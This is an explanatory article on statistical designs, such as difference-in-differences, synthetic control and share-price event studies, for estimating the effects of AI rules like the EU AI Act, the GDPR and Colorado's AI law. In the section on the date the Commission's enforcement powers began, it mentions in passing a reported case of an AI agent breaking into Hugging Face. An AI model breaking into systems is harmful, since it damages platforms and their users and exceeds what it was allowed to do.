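# Estimating the effects of AI regulation from the dates of announcements and enforcement

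## How a dated rule can reveal its own effect

An AI regulation has several dates. A legislature passes it on one day, its duties start to bind companies on another, and a regulator issues the first order or fine some time later. Researchers can use these dates to estimate the rule's effects. If harmful incidents become less common at one of these dates among the firms the rule covers, but not among similar firms elsewhere, the rule is a plausible cause. *Difference-in-Differences Designs* (Baker, Callaway and colleagues, 2025) traces this reasoning to the physician Ignaz Semmelweis in the 1840s. Its best-known form is called difference-in-differences. The paper cites a count for 2018 in which almost a quarter of the empirical working papers from the National Bureau of Economic Research, a large American research organization, mentioned the method.

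The obvious way to judge a rule, comparing the numbers before and after it, mixes the rule's effect with the effects of anything else that changed. In 1955, car accidents killed 324 people in Connecticut, a record for the decade. On December 23, Governor Abraham Ribicoff announced that anyone convicted of speeding would lose their license for thirty days. The next year 284 people died, and Ribicoff claimed that the crackdown had saved forty lives. Campbell and Ross challenged this claim in *The Connecticut Crackdown on Speeding* (1968). Some or all of the drop could have come from a dry winter, safer cars or luck.

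AI use changes faster than road deaths do. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the share of mathematics preprints acknowledging the use of AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. If a government had put a disclosure rule for AI-assisted research into force that June, anyone comparing before with after would have credited the rule with the whole sixfold rise in disclosure. AI products change just as fast. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive seven* reported that the top place on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite measure of language model performance, has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, with a median stay of about seven weeks. A study that compares the six months before a rule with the six months after it is therefore also comparing different technologies.

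### Potential outcomes

The governor lacked the counterfactual, which is the number of deaths Connecticut would have had in 1956 without the crackdown. Statisticians express this idea with potential outcomes. For a unit $i$ (such as a firm, a state or a website) at time $t$, $Y_{i,t}(1)$ is the outcome if the rule comes to cover the unit, and $Y_{i,t}(0)$ is the outcome if it never does. The effect of the rule on that unit is $Y_{i,t}(1)-Y_{i,t}(0)$. Only one of the two outcomes happens, so nobody can observe the effect on any single unit.

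Studies therefore aim at an average. Let $D_i=1$ for the units under the rule and $D_i=0$ for the rest, and let period 1 fall before the rule and period 2 after it. The average effect on those covered is

$$\tau = E[Y_{i,2}(1)\mid D_i=1] - E[Y_{i,2}(0)\mid D_i=1].$$

The first term is the average outcome among covered units after the rule, which anyone with the data can compute. The second term can't be observed, so we have to estimate it. Two simple comparisons do this, but each relies on an assumption that is doubtful for AI companies. A before-and-after comparison uses the covered units' average from before the rule, which works only if nothing but the rule would have changed the outcome. A comparison of covered and uncovered units after the rule uses the uncovered units' average, which works only if the two groups would have had the same average without the rule.

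### Difference-in-differences

Difference-in-differences lets the groups start from different levels and lets the world change, as long as it changes by the same amount for both. Roth, Sant’Anna and colleagues (2022), in *What’s Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, set out the derivation. It starts from the parallel trends assumption:

$$E[Y_{i,2}(0)-Y_{i,1}(0)\mid D_i=1] = E[Y_{i,2}(0)-Y_{i,1}(0)\mid D_i=0].$$

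Moving one term across gives the missing counterfactual:

$$E[Y_{i,2}(0)\mid D_i=1] = E[Y_{i,1}(0)\mid D_i=1] + E[Y_{i,2}(0)-Y_{i,1}(0)\mid D_i=0].$$

Everything on the right is now observable. The comparison group never comes under the rule, so its data show $Y(0)$ in both periods. The covered group's data show $Y(0)$ in period 1, provided that nobody reacted early. Substituting this into the definition of $\tau$ leaves

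$$\tau = E[Y_{i,2}-Y_{i,1}\mid D_i=1] - E[Y_{i,2}-Y_{i,1}\mid D_i=0],$$

the change among covered units minus the change among the others.

Here is an invented case. One state adopts an AI rule and a similar state does not, and both count AI incidents each month.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| State with the rule | 40 | 50 | +10 |
| State without it | 30 | 45 | +15 |

Incidents rose by 10 in the state with the new law and by 15 in the state without it. Adding 15 to the first state's original 40 gives a counterfactual of 55. The first state recorded 50, so the estimated effect is −5. Looking only at the first state's increase, or only at the two states after the rule (50 against 45), would have suggested that the law did harm.

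The estimate depends on whether "the same change" means the same number of incidents or the same proportion. Incidents in the second state rose by 15, which was an increase of half. If incidents in the first state would also have risen by half without the rule, its counterfactual is 60 and the rule prevented ten incidents a month instead of five. The choice can even reverse the sign of the estimate. If the first state had recorded 57 incidents, the estimated effect would be +2 by addition and −3 by proportion, so the rule would appear harmful under one assumption and beneficial under the other. The textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) describes the same general problem using wages, where parallel trends in wages do not imply parallel trends in their logarithms. The choice hardly matters for a quantity that barely grows, but few quantities in AI grow that slowly.

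Analysts also have to choose how to average. Baker and colleagues illustrate this with Medicaid, the American public health insurance for people on low incomes, which some states expanded in 2014 and others did not. Yearly deaths per 100,000 adults of working age rose by 9.3 in the average county of the expanding states and by 9.1 in the average county elsewhere. The estimated effect is 0.1 after rounding, which is close to zero. Weighting each county by its adult population changes the rises to 3.7 and 6.3 and the estimate to −2.6, with a standard error of 1.5. Baker and colleagues offer these figures for teaching and do not claim them as the best estimate of the expansion's effect. The first estimate is for the average county and the second is for the average adult, so neither corrects the other. An analyst of an AI rule similarly has to choose between the average developer and the average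 user, and in the second case one or two companies may determine the result.

Studies usually do the subtraction with a regression, which gives exactly the same number when there are two groups and two periods. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) applies such a regression to American state laws on AI-generated content in elections. The regression includes a constant for each state and one for each election year. It then estimates whether candidates used less AI content once their state's law was in force, compared with earlier candidates in that state and candidates elsewhere in the same year.

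The method depends on three assumptions. Parallel trends means that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule. If that is false, the estimate mixes the rule's effect with whatever was already driving the groups apart. No anticipation means that nobody responds before the date the analyst treats as the start. If some do, the "before" figure already contains part of the effect, and *Refining the Notion of No Anticipation in Difference-in-Differences Studies* (2025) shows that the estimate is off by exactly the size of that early response. No spillover means that the rule does not affect the comparison units. If incidents move to a neighboring state in the comparison group, the estimate counts them twice, as a fall in one state and a rise in the other.

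### Four other designs

Comparing a single period before a rule with a single period after it doesn't show when the response happened. Event-time estimates repeat the subtraction for every week or month, always against the same period before the rule. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) provides a clear example, though from a product launch rather than a law. The petition site Change.org gave users in the United States, Great Britain and Canada its AI tool eleven weeks before Australians got it. The study estimates one overall effect and then a separate effect for each week of access. Analysts also compute estimates for the periods before the start, which should be near zero. Estimates that drift from zero cast doubt on the parallel-trends assumption. Finding no drift is only mildly reassuring because, as Roth and colleagues warn, these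 checks often have too little statistical power to detect a real divergence.

Synthetic control is used when a rule covers one unit and no other single unit resembles it. The analyst builds a stand-in from a weighted average of uncovered units, with non-negative weights that add up to one, chosen so that the average tracks the covered unit before the rule. The gap between the two after the rule is the estimated effect. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, used this method to study the TAKE IT DOWN Act, the US federal law against publishing intimate images of people, including AI-made ones, without their consent. They built a stand-in for a forum section devoted to deepfakes from other pornographic sections of the same website. The method assumes that the stand-in fits well before the law and would have continued to fit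 without it, and that the law doesn't affect the other sections.

A return event study uses share prices to measure how an announcement changed investors' expectations of a company's profits. The analyst estimates how the company's shares usually move with the market, uses this to predict their return on the day of the announcement, and subtracts the predicted return from the actual return to get the abnormal return. Suppose a stock usually moves 1.2% for every 1% the market moves, and the market falls 1% on the day a regulator announces a rule. The predicted return is −1.2%, so if the stock falls 4%, the abnormal return is −2.8%. This does not measure the rule's effect on safety.

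The interrupted time series uses the least data, just one series of numbers that spans the date of the rule, with no comparison group. The analyst fits the trend before the date, extends it, and estimates the effect as the gap between the extended trend and what happened. This is better than the governor's method because the earlier years show how much the numbers vary anyway. Campbell and Ross plotted Connecticut's deaths from 1951 to 1959 and found that the famous drop of 1956 was less than half the size of the rise the year before, and barely larger than the drops of 1952, 1954 and 1958.

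Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002), in *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference*, nonetheless rank the interrupted time series among the most powerful designs of its kind, especially with further elements added. In their example, the trend in traffic deaths changed in San Diego and Arizona around the time of new driving laws, while El Paso, which had no new law, saw no comparable change. Their confidence is better justified for road deaths than for AI, where trends are less stable and so less safe to extend. Suppose the invented state above had counted 36, 38 and 40 incidents in the three months before its rule. Extending that trend predicts 42 for the next month, and the state recorded 50, so the estimated effect is +8. Difference-in-differences gave −5 for the same month. A popular new model released that month could explain the whole discrepancy if it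 increased incidents everywhere. The increase would also appear in the second state's figures, but one state's figures alone can't separate it from the effect of the rule.

Gradual compliance makes a rule's effect even harder to identify. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) examines a company mandate that led software developers to adopt AI tools at different times. In a simulation, each developer's output jumps at the moment of adoption, but averaging output across developers around the mandate date turns these jumps into a slow ramp. A fast-moving technology also produces a slow ramp without a mandate.

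New rules often change how records are kept, and a comparison group does not solve this problem. Campbell and Ross cite Prussia, where recorded suicides rose by 20% between 1882 and 1883, when the national civil service took over the records from the local police. A law that requires AI companies to report incidents could easily raise incident counts in the same way, and only where the law applies.

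### Why the date is rarely random

All of these designs are quasi-experimental, which means that someone other than the researcher decides who comes under the rule and when, and the choice is not random. Because there is no random assignment to make the groups alike on average, the analyst has to list the other plausible explanations for a change and look for data that would rule each one out. *Reforms as Experiments* (Campbell, 1969) presented such designs as a way to apply the logic of laboratory experiments outside the laboratory.

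One rival explanation, that the outcome caused the rule, is unusually hard to eliminate. Campbell and Ross observe that high casualties do not cause a tornado, so before-and-after figures for a tornado are fairly trustworthy. But a record year for road deaths very plausibly did cause the crackdown, and a record year tends to be followed by a more ordinary one whatever the governor does, which statisticians call regression to the mean. In the invented example, suppose that the state's normal level was 34 incidents and that the legislature acted because of a freak month with 40. Without the rule, the count would have returned to 34 and then risen by 15, like everyone else's, to 49. The state recorded 50, so the rule did nothing useful, but difference-in-differences still gives an estimate of five incidents prevented.

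A longer record helps somewhat. Rhode Island had no crackdown, yet its deaths were also high in 1955 and fell even more steeply in 1956, which looks like strong evidence against crediting Ribicoff's crackdown. Over the next three years, though, deaths rose steadily in Rhode Island and kept falling in Connecticut, and regression to the mean does not readily explain a widening gap. Campbell and Ross found a sustained decline but no unequivocal proof that the crackdown caused it.

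Parallel trends can hold even if a state regulates because it has always had more incidents than its neighbors, since a constant difference in level cancels in the subtraction. The problem arises when a state regulates because incidents have just spiked. *Parallel Trends and Dynamic Choices* (2022) finds that the assumption is likely to fail whenever decisions depend on past outcomes. *Selection and parallel trends* (2022) describes a "no-free-lunch" trade-off in which an analyst who assumes nothing about how units came under a rule must in effect assume that no hidden influence on them varies over time.

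Shahn (2022), in *When Do Outcome-Driven Treatments Break Parallel Trends?*, tested this with 10 million simulated subjects, three ways for outcomes to evolve and three choices of comparison group. When past outcomes influenced who got treated, parallel trends held in only one combination, where outcomes wander with no tendency to return to a normal level and the comparison group is everyone not yet treated. Shahn considers that way of evolving the least realistic of the three. His rule of thumb is that difference-in-differences is better suited to studying a measure's unintended effects than its effect on the problem it was meant to solve. This makes it harder to use the method to find out whether AI rules work. A legislature that bans deepfakes after a wave of them has timed the ban in response to deepfakes. It probably hasn't considered how many small image-editing companies closed that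 quarter, so a study of the closures would be more reliable than a study of the deepfakes.

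## Which date counts as the start of a rule

Difference-in-differences needs a period before the rule and a period after it, but laws rarely have one obvious dividing date. The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, in April 2021 but couldn't fine developers of general-purpose models under it until August 2026. The signing date below comes from EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, and the date of the first information requests comes from Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The other dates from 2024 onward come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

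| Date | Step | What was new for companies |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act | News that a law might come |
| 13 June 2024 | Parliament and Council sign it | A final text |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force | Almost nothing |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain AI practices apply | A duty |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models apply | A duty, with no power to enforce it |
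| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers over those models begin | A threat of orders and fines |
| 29 August 2026 | The Commission sends its first formal information requests | Evidence that it would use its powers |

Companies often know what is coming before the official date, because drafts leak and negotiators announce a political agreement before the final votes. Negotiators agreed on the EU's 2026 amendments to the AI Act in May, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. The Parliament formally approved them on 16 June and the Council on 29 June (Council of the EU, 2026). A study that uses the signing date as the start therefore begins after most of the news is out.

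A change among covered companies after April 2021 would be an effect of news of the proposed law. It would probably be smaller than the effect of the law itself, because companies couldn't be sure the law would pass. Studies of share prices correct for this by accounting for how likely investors thought a rule was. A change in August 2025 would be closer to the effect of a legal duty, because from then on developers of general-purpose models had to document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. But until 2 August 2026 the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these developers, could only engage with them informally, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. Any further change from that date would be the effect of a credible threat of enforcement.

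Legal shorthand can hide the difference between when a rule applies and when a regulator can enforce it. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) uses "applicable" to mean enforceable by a regulator, which is wrong for general-purpose models, whose rules applied for a year before regulators could enforce them. The date of entry into force, 1 August 2024, is the least useful, because the text was already final and companies had no new duties until later.

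Other events around August 2026 also make it hard to isolate the effect of the Commission's new powers. *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (European Commission, 2026) announced that rules requiring chatbots to identify themselves and deepfakes to carry labels took effect on the same day as the powers. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) adds that the powers arrived just after reports that an AI agent running on OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Developers who tightened their security that month may have feared either a fine or another break-in. The publication of training-data summaries would be a better outcome to study, because the duty to publish them had already applied to new models for a year and only the threat of enforcement was new.

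Enforcement actions against particular companies raise the problem of selection again. More than 30 of the companies that received the first requests had not published these summaries and had stayed out of informal talks with the AI Office, Mondaq reports. The AI Office picked them because they were behind, so it would be hard to attribute any later improvement to the requests alone. By late November 2026, the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, while campaigners urged it to move to evaluations, market removals and fines.

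### How an early response distorts the estimate

Piccininni, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Stensrud (2025), in *Refining the Notion of No Anticipation*, point out that the no-anticipation assumption seems impossible to violate, because causes precede effects. One way to resolve this is to treat the news as a cause with its own date. For example, if a company reads in May about a duty that begins in August, the news can lead it to make changes in June, before the duty itself can have any effect.

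Call the period before any news 0, the period between announcement and application 1, and the period after application 2. Let $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ be the average effects on covered firms, in periods 1 and 2, of having the law (news included) rather than never having it. Under parallel trends, a comparison of periods 1 and 2 gives

$$E[Y_{i,2}-Y_{i,1}\mid D_i=1]-E[Y_{i,2}-Y_{i,1}\mid D_i=0]=\tau_2-\tau_1.$$

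An analyst gets $\tau_2$ only if $\tau_1$ is zero. In the two invented cases below, activity at the comparison firms stays at 100 throughout.

| | Before the news | After announcement | After application | Estimate from the middle period | Lasting effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms cut back early | 100 | 96 | 90 | −6 | −10 |
| Firms rush out releases | 100 | 104 | 98 | −6 | −2 |

Both cases give an estimate of −6. This understates the law's effect when firms cut back early, and is three times the lasting effect when they rush to beat the deadline. The rush can distort the estimate further if the four extra releases were moved forward from the first quarter after the deadline. That quarter then has 94 releases, and comparing it with the quarter before gives an estimate of −10, five times the lasting effect.

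Someone who sees only the series 100, 96, 90 also can't rule out that the first drop had nothing to do with the law. If the covered firms were already declining by 4 per period, they would have reached 92 anyway, and the law accounts for only −2. Malani and Reif (2015), in *Interpreting Pre-trends as Anticipation*, observe that researchers who find a change before a law's adoption conventionally attribute it to the way places came to adopt the law, although anticipation would produce the same pattern. The analyst should add the early drop to the effect if it was anticipation, but subtract it if it was a trend that would have continued.

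### What the remedies assume

The simplest remedy is to move the baseline to before anyone had heard of the rule. This recovers −10 in the first invented case and −2 in the second, but it makes the parallel-trends assumption more demanding. Sant’Anna (2025), in *Causal Inference using Difference-in-Differences*, notes that the groups must then also move in parallel during some periods before the rule, and that if both assumptions fail, the usual checks may not reveal it. For the AI Act, the baseline would have to fall before April 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT. The comparison companies would then have to match the covered ones through the entire boom that followed, which is a strong assumption.

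The analyst also has to know when the first news came, which can differ between parts of the same law. A ban on AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent entered the AI Act only with the 2026 amendment, so April 2021 is far too early a start date for the makers of such systems. To check whether a reaction began sooner than expected, the analyst can rerun the analysis with a false, earlier start date, as Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro did in their study of deepfakes.

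Analysts can also drop the period between announcement and application. This keeps the early response out of the "before" average, provided that the response didn't start before that period or continue after it. But it also discards information that a regulator would want. In the second case, dropping the middle period gives the right lasting effect but leaves out the four products that firms rushed out before the safety rules applied.

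Estimating the effect in each phase separately, always relative to the period before the news, keeps that information. The estimates are then −4 and −10 in the first case, and +4 and −2 in the second. This approach requires the same long stretch of parallel trends, enough data in each phase, and no other large event that affects one group at the same dates.

The most ambitious remedy is to model what people expected. A common shortcut puts the law's later status into the regression as a stand-in for earlier expectations, which assumes that people predicted the law fairly well. Malani and Reif propose instrumental variables instead, since nobody can observe expectations directly. An instrument is something that affects the outcome only by changing what people expect. In the 2010 version of their paper, they applied their framework to tort reform, meaning laws that limit lawsuits for damages,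 and found that accounting for anticipation doubled the estimated effect on the supply of doctors. The estimate is reliable only if the model of expectations is, and a valid instrument for what AI developers expect a legislature to do would be hard to find.

### The GDPR and American venture capital

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law, suits phase-by-phase estimation because it was enacted in April 2016, about two years before it became enforceable on 25 May 2018. In *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025) used both dates to test whether the law drove American investors away from European start-ups.

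They combined two commercial databases, VentureXpert and Crunchbase, into a sample of 97,717 investment deals from 2014 to 2019. They then counted deals per month in each of 24 EU member states (Britain included) and in the 50 US states and the District of Columbia. For state $s$ in month $t$, their model of the number of deals $y_{st}$ is essentially

$$E[y_{st}]=\exp(\alpha_s+\alpha_t+\beta_1\,\text{EU}_s\times\text{Enact}_t+\beta_2\,\text{EU}_s\times\text{Rollout}_t+\delta X_{st}).$$

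The $\alpha$ terms are constants for each state and each month, and $X_{st}$ contains economic conditions such as unemployment. $\text{Enact}_t$ is 1 between the two dates and $\text{Rollout}_t$ is 1 after the second, so both effects are relative to the period before April 2016. Because of the exponential, the model assumes that deals in both regions would have changed by the same proportion without the GDPR. The estimates for European start-ups, converted into percentages, are as follows.

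| Type of deal | April 2016 to May 2018 | After May 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Led by a US investor | +9% | −21% |
| Led by an EU investor | +8% | −13% |
| Only US investors | +11% | −19% |
| Only EU investors | +7% | −9% |

Every estimate for the period after the rollout is statistically significant, and none for the period after enactment is. The fall in deals led by EU investors after the rollout is significant only at the 10% level. Jia and colleagues conclude that investors reacted when the law became enforceable. They suggest the costs became clear only then, because many of the large platforms that start-ups depend on announced how they would comply around that time.

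That is plausible, but the data don't rule out a large early response. For deals led by US investors, the 95% confidence interval around the +9% estimate runs from a fall of about 7% to a rise of about 28%. The result also depends on the baseline. If the study had compared the rollout with the two years just before it, the same coefficients would have given a fall of 27% instead of 21%.

Even the early baseline starts two years after the Commission proposed the GDPR in January 2012, so the study can't detect any retreat that had already happened by 2014. Its tests found no significant divergence between the regions before April 2016, but they cover only the two years before that date.

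The comparison group also complicates the estimate. For deals led by a US investor, the regression compares Americans investing in Europe with Europeans investing in America. For deals with only US investors, it compares Americans investing abroad with Americans investing at home. If an investor moved a deal from Europe to the US because of the GDPR, this second comparison counts the move twice, as a loss in Europe and a gain in the US.

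The pattern across start-ups supports the GDPR as the cause. US-led deals fell by about 25% for start-ups that rely heavily on data and by about 15% for the rest. They also fell more when a start-up had never raised money before than when the same lead investor was investing in it again. The drop in US investors' deals in Europe shrank from as much as 26% during the first ten months to about 15% at the end of 2019, so a study that stopped after a year would have overestimated the lasting effect.

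The dollar figure is less reliable. NBER's *Privacy Regulation and Transatlantic Venture Investment* (2025), a summary for a wider audience, repeats the estimate that US investment flows to the EU fell by about $1.6 billion a year. Jia and colleagues got this number by applying a 10% fall to the average amount invested in European deals with at least one US investor. The fall is statistically significant only at the 10% level, and the average includes money from the US investors' European partners. The average also looks doubtful, because Jia and colleagues report $55.0 million per state and month for deals with any US investor but $58.9 million for deals led by one, even though the first group includes the second.

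The findings have changed between versions. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) reported negative effects on European ventures within months of the rollout. *GDPR and the Localness of Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2019) examined the distance between investors and start-ups, and listed repeat investments among the deals with a pronounced effect. By 2025, the reported effect was smaller for repeat investments than for others.

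Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) have since revised the paper under the same title, with a different design and with Seo replacing Jia as an author. They now use a triple difference, which takes the gap between Europe and the United States in industries that depend heavily on data and subtracts the same gap in industries that don't. This removes the effect of anything that hit all European start-ups equally, such as a general loss of confidence in the European economy. They find a relative decline of 19.2% in funding rounds with US investors and no European ones. That is almost the same as the 19% in the table, but it measures how much worse data-heavy industries did than other industries, so it excludes any harm the GDPR did to both. The abstract gives no separate estimate for 2016.

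### What a postponed deadline can reveal

When a legislature postpones a deadline, the same companies face the duty later than planned, which looks like a second experiment. The 2026 amendment to the AI Act, called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moves the start date for systems in sensitive areas such as hiring and credit from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, it moves the date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The amendment came into force on 27 July 2026 (Future of Privacy Forum, 2026), six days before the first of the old deadlines.

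According to the regulation, the EU made this delay because technical standards and national authorities were late and compliance had turned out to be more burdensome than expected. The postponed duties were therefore ones that companies were not ready for, which makes the duties that went ahead on time a poor comparison. Companies could also see the delay coming, because the Commission had proposed the Omnibus in November 2025. For the next eight months the old deadline was still the law, but a company could reasonably expect a postponement and stop preparing.

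Suppose the delay really had been random, and all companies had already cut their activity from 100 to 96 in preparation. One group gets a postponement and stays at 96, while the duty applies to the other group on time and reduces its activity to 90. The difference of −6 is the effect of applying the duty now rather than later to companies that have already prepared for it and still expect it. It leaves out the four points that both groups lost beforehand. If the postponed companies had gone back to 100, the difference would have been −10, which would have shown that their preparations were reversible. Companies can reverse some preparations, such as canceling a product, but can't recover the money they spent on lawyers.

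An abandoned deadline is also useful as a false date. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems did not start on 2 August 2026 as planned, so they were not the direct cause of any change in hiring software around then. Such a change could have come from preparations already under way, or from other rules in the Act that did start that day.

The Omnibus may also produce the kind of rush described in the second invented case. A developer that lawfully puts one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the new deadline can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, unless the design changes significantly. A burst of launches in November 2027 would be unsurprising, and using that autumn as a baseline would make the return to normal look like an effect of the requirements. The rule requiring machine-readable marks on AI-generated content has a similar cutoff.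 Providers with systems on the market before 2 August 2026 have until 2 December to comply, while newer systems get no grace period. For four months this creates two groups under the same law, but providers could choose which side of the cutoff to launch on.

Colorado went further and discarded the rule companies had prepared for. Governor Jared Polis signed the state's AI Act in May 2024, with a start date of 1 February 2026. In August 2025 he signed a delay until 30 June 2026, according to Akin Gump's *Colorado Postpones Implementation of Colorado AI Act, SB 24-205* (2025). Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law on 9 April 2026, and the US Department of Justice intervened on its side. Mondaq's *Colorado AI Law In Flux* (2026) reports that on 27 April the court approved an agreement that the state's attorney general would not enforce the law until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request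 for an injunction. It also reports that on 14 May Polis signed a replacement, which starts on 1 January 2027 and requires notices, explanations and human review instead of the old law's impact assessments. In October, Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) told companies with compliance programs built around those assessments that their statute would never take effect.

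Colorado's original duties never applied to anyone, which makes the case quite informative for researchers. If Colorado employers changed their hiring tools between May 2024 and the spring of 2026, and similar employers elsewhere did not, the difference would be an effect of expecting a rule, separate from any effect of the duty itself. Using the law's later status as a stand-in for expectations would fail completely here, because people expected duties that never took effect.

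The effect might still be small, since businesses were struggling to work out how to comply even before the first delay, according to Reed Smith's *Colorado AI Act delayed further revisions likely*. Outcomes from 2027 will show little about the original law. The replacement imposes different duties and, because it drops the old exemption for small businesses, covers a different set of companies, as National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026) notes.

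As of late October 2026, Colorado's law still required companies to comply from 1 January 2027, but the court's order barred the attorney general, who alone can enforce the law, from starting any action. The duty may therefore take effect before anyone can enforce it, as the EU's rules for general-purpose models did in August 2025.

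## What share prices show on announcement days

Credible news of a costly legal duty should lower a company's share price within hours, often years before the duty takes effect. A return event study measures this early reaction. Because it compares individual days, new AI products have little time to distort the comparison.

### From a share price to a test

The analyst first picks an estimation window, a stretch of ordinary trading days that shows how a company's shares usually move with the market. *The Price of Permission* (2026), a study of firms that became eligible under two stock index providers' rules in 2023, uses the period from 250 to 30 trading days before the event. Over that window it fits the market model,

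$$r_{i,d}=\alpha_i+\beta_i r_{m,d}+\epsilon_{i,d},$$

where $r_{i,d}$ is the return of firm $i$ on day $d$ and $r_{m,d}$ is the market's return. Subtracting the fitted model's prediction, $\hat\alpha_i+\hat\beta_i r_{m,d}$, from the actual return gives each day's abnormal return, and adding these up over several days gives the cumulative abnormal return, or CAR.

The end of the estimation window matters if news leaks. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) describes a method for studying bank fines in which the window ends two days before the event. If rumors had been pushing the shares down for three weeks, the model would treat part of that slide as normal. Ending the window 30 days before the event avoids this, but the estimate of $\beta_i$ then relies on slightly older data, which could matter for a company that has just moved into AI.

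To test whether the CAR is unusual, the analyst compares it with the size of the model's errors in the estimation window. If the daily errors are independent and have standard deviation $\sigma$, the CAR over $L$ days has a standard deviation of about $\sigma\sqrt{L}$. If $\sigma$ is 1.5% for the invented stock from earlier, its abnormal return of −2.8% on the announcement day gives a test statistic of −2.8/1.5, or about −1.9, just short of the usual threshold of 1.96. If the analyst uses three days and the abnormal return is zero on the other two, the statistic is about −1.1. A longer window captures leaks and slow reactions but adds noise. Because the result can depend on the window, a study that tries many and reports only one deserves suspicion.

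### When every firm gets the news on the same day

Averaging over many firms usually cancels out the noise, but much less so when they all share one event day. If $N$ firms have errors with standard deviation $\sigma$ and an average correlation of $\rho$ with each other, the standard error of their average abnormal return is

$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1+(N-1)\rho}{N}}.$$

If the announcement-day returns of 500 firms each have a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 2% and are uncorrelated, the standard error of their average is 0.09%. A correlation $\rho$ of just 0.05 between each pair of firms raises it to 0.46%. An average fall of 0.5% would then have a test statistic of −1.1, but an analyst who ignored the correlation would report −5.6. Adding more firms hardly helps, because the standard error cannot fall below $\sigma\sqrt{\rho}$, which is 0.45% here.

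Comparing firms more exposed to a rule with firms less exposed removes market-wide shocks, but not shocks specific to AI companies. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) sorts firms by how strongly their shares respond to AI developments. The most sensitive firms outperformed the least sensitive by 1.7% in the days after major developers released new models. If a rule were announced in the same week as a new model, a gap like that could easily be mistaken for the rule's effect.

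One response is to combine the firms into a single portfolio that holds the exposed shares and bets against the unexposed ones. The portfolio's returns on ordinary days reflect any movements the firms share, so its past returns give a standard error that accounts for them. However, 500 firms then supply only one observation. Another response is to add factors to the market model, such as the difference in returns between small and large companies. When *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* adjusts for five standard factors and for momentum (the tendency of recent winners to keep winning), the 1.7% gap falls to 0.9% and is significant only at the 10% level. Neither method can separate the effects of two pieces of news that affect the same firms on the same day.

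Shen (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Opportunity, and Regulatory Uncertainty*, applied the portfolio approach to President Biden's October 30, 2023 executive order on AI. He measured each firm's exposure by the share of AI vocabulary in its conference calls with analysts, then sorted firms into five portfolios. Over the ten trading days after the order, the most exposed firms trailed the least exposed by 1.84%, with a test statistic of −2.49. The gap shrank when he left out large firms. Shen concludes that regulation mainly threatens large companies already established in AI. He finds no comparable gap after Trump's election in 2016 or Biden's in 2020.

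The evidence is suggestive, but other AI news could have moved share prices during the ten trading days. The estimated gap is about as large as the gap after a single major model release, though the two studies measure exposure differently. Shen also adjusts only for the market's return, so a general shift away from large technology shares could produce the same pattern. Trump revoked the order in early 2025, and the firms that lost in 2023 should then have gained. In principle this provides a second test, but it would be no cleaner than the first because the Chinese company DeepSeek launched a cheap and capable model at around the same time.

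### Correcting for what investors expected

A price can only respond to the part of the news that investors didn't already expect. Let $V_0$ be a share's value without the rule, $V_1$ its value with the rule, and $p$ the probability that investors gave the rule beforehand. If they don't demand extra compensation for the uncertainty, the price before the announcement is

$$pV_1+(1-p)V_0.$$

If the announcement makes the rule certain, the price becomes $V_1$. The change is therefore

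$$V_1-\left[pV_1+(1-p)V_0\right]=(1-p)(V_1-V_0),$$

or $(1-p)$ times the full effect. Suppose a rule would lower a company's value from 100 to 95 and investors think it 80% likely. The shares already trade at 96, and the announcement takes them to 95, so a loss of 5% appears as a loss of about 1%.

The correction divides the observed reaction by $1-p$, which makes the estimate very sensitive to $p$ when investors were nearly certain of the rule. An observed fall of 1% implies a full effect of −2% if $p$ was 50%, −5% if it was 80% and −10% if it was 90%. Share prices are no less noisy when an announcement is less surprising, so dividing by $1-p$ also magnifies the standard error. An event study of a widely expected rule will therefore often find no statistically significant effect, even if the rule is expensive.

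Many announcements leave it uncertain whether a rule will be adopted. If a proposal raises the probability of adoption from $p$ to $q$, the price changes by $(q-p)(V_1-V_0)$. In April 2021 the AI Act still had to get through the Parliament and the Council, so even a perfect measurement of that day's surprise would capture only part of the effect investors expected from the finished law. If a rule is rejected, the price changes by $-p(V_1-V_0)$. In the example, rejection would raise the shares from 96 to 100, or about 4%. When a rule is nearly certain to pass, its rejection therefore reveals much more about its expected effect than its passage would.

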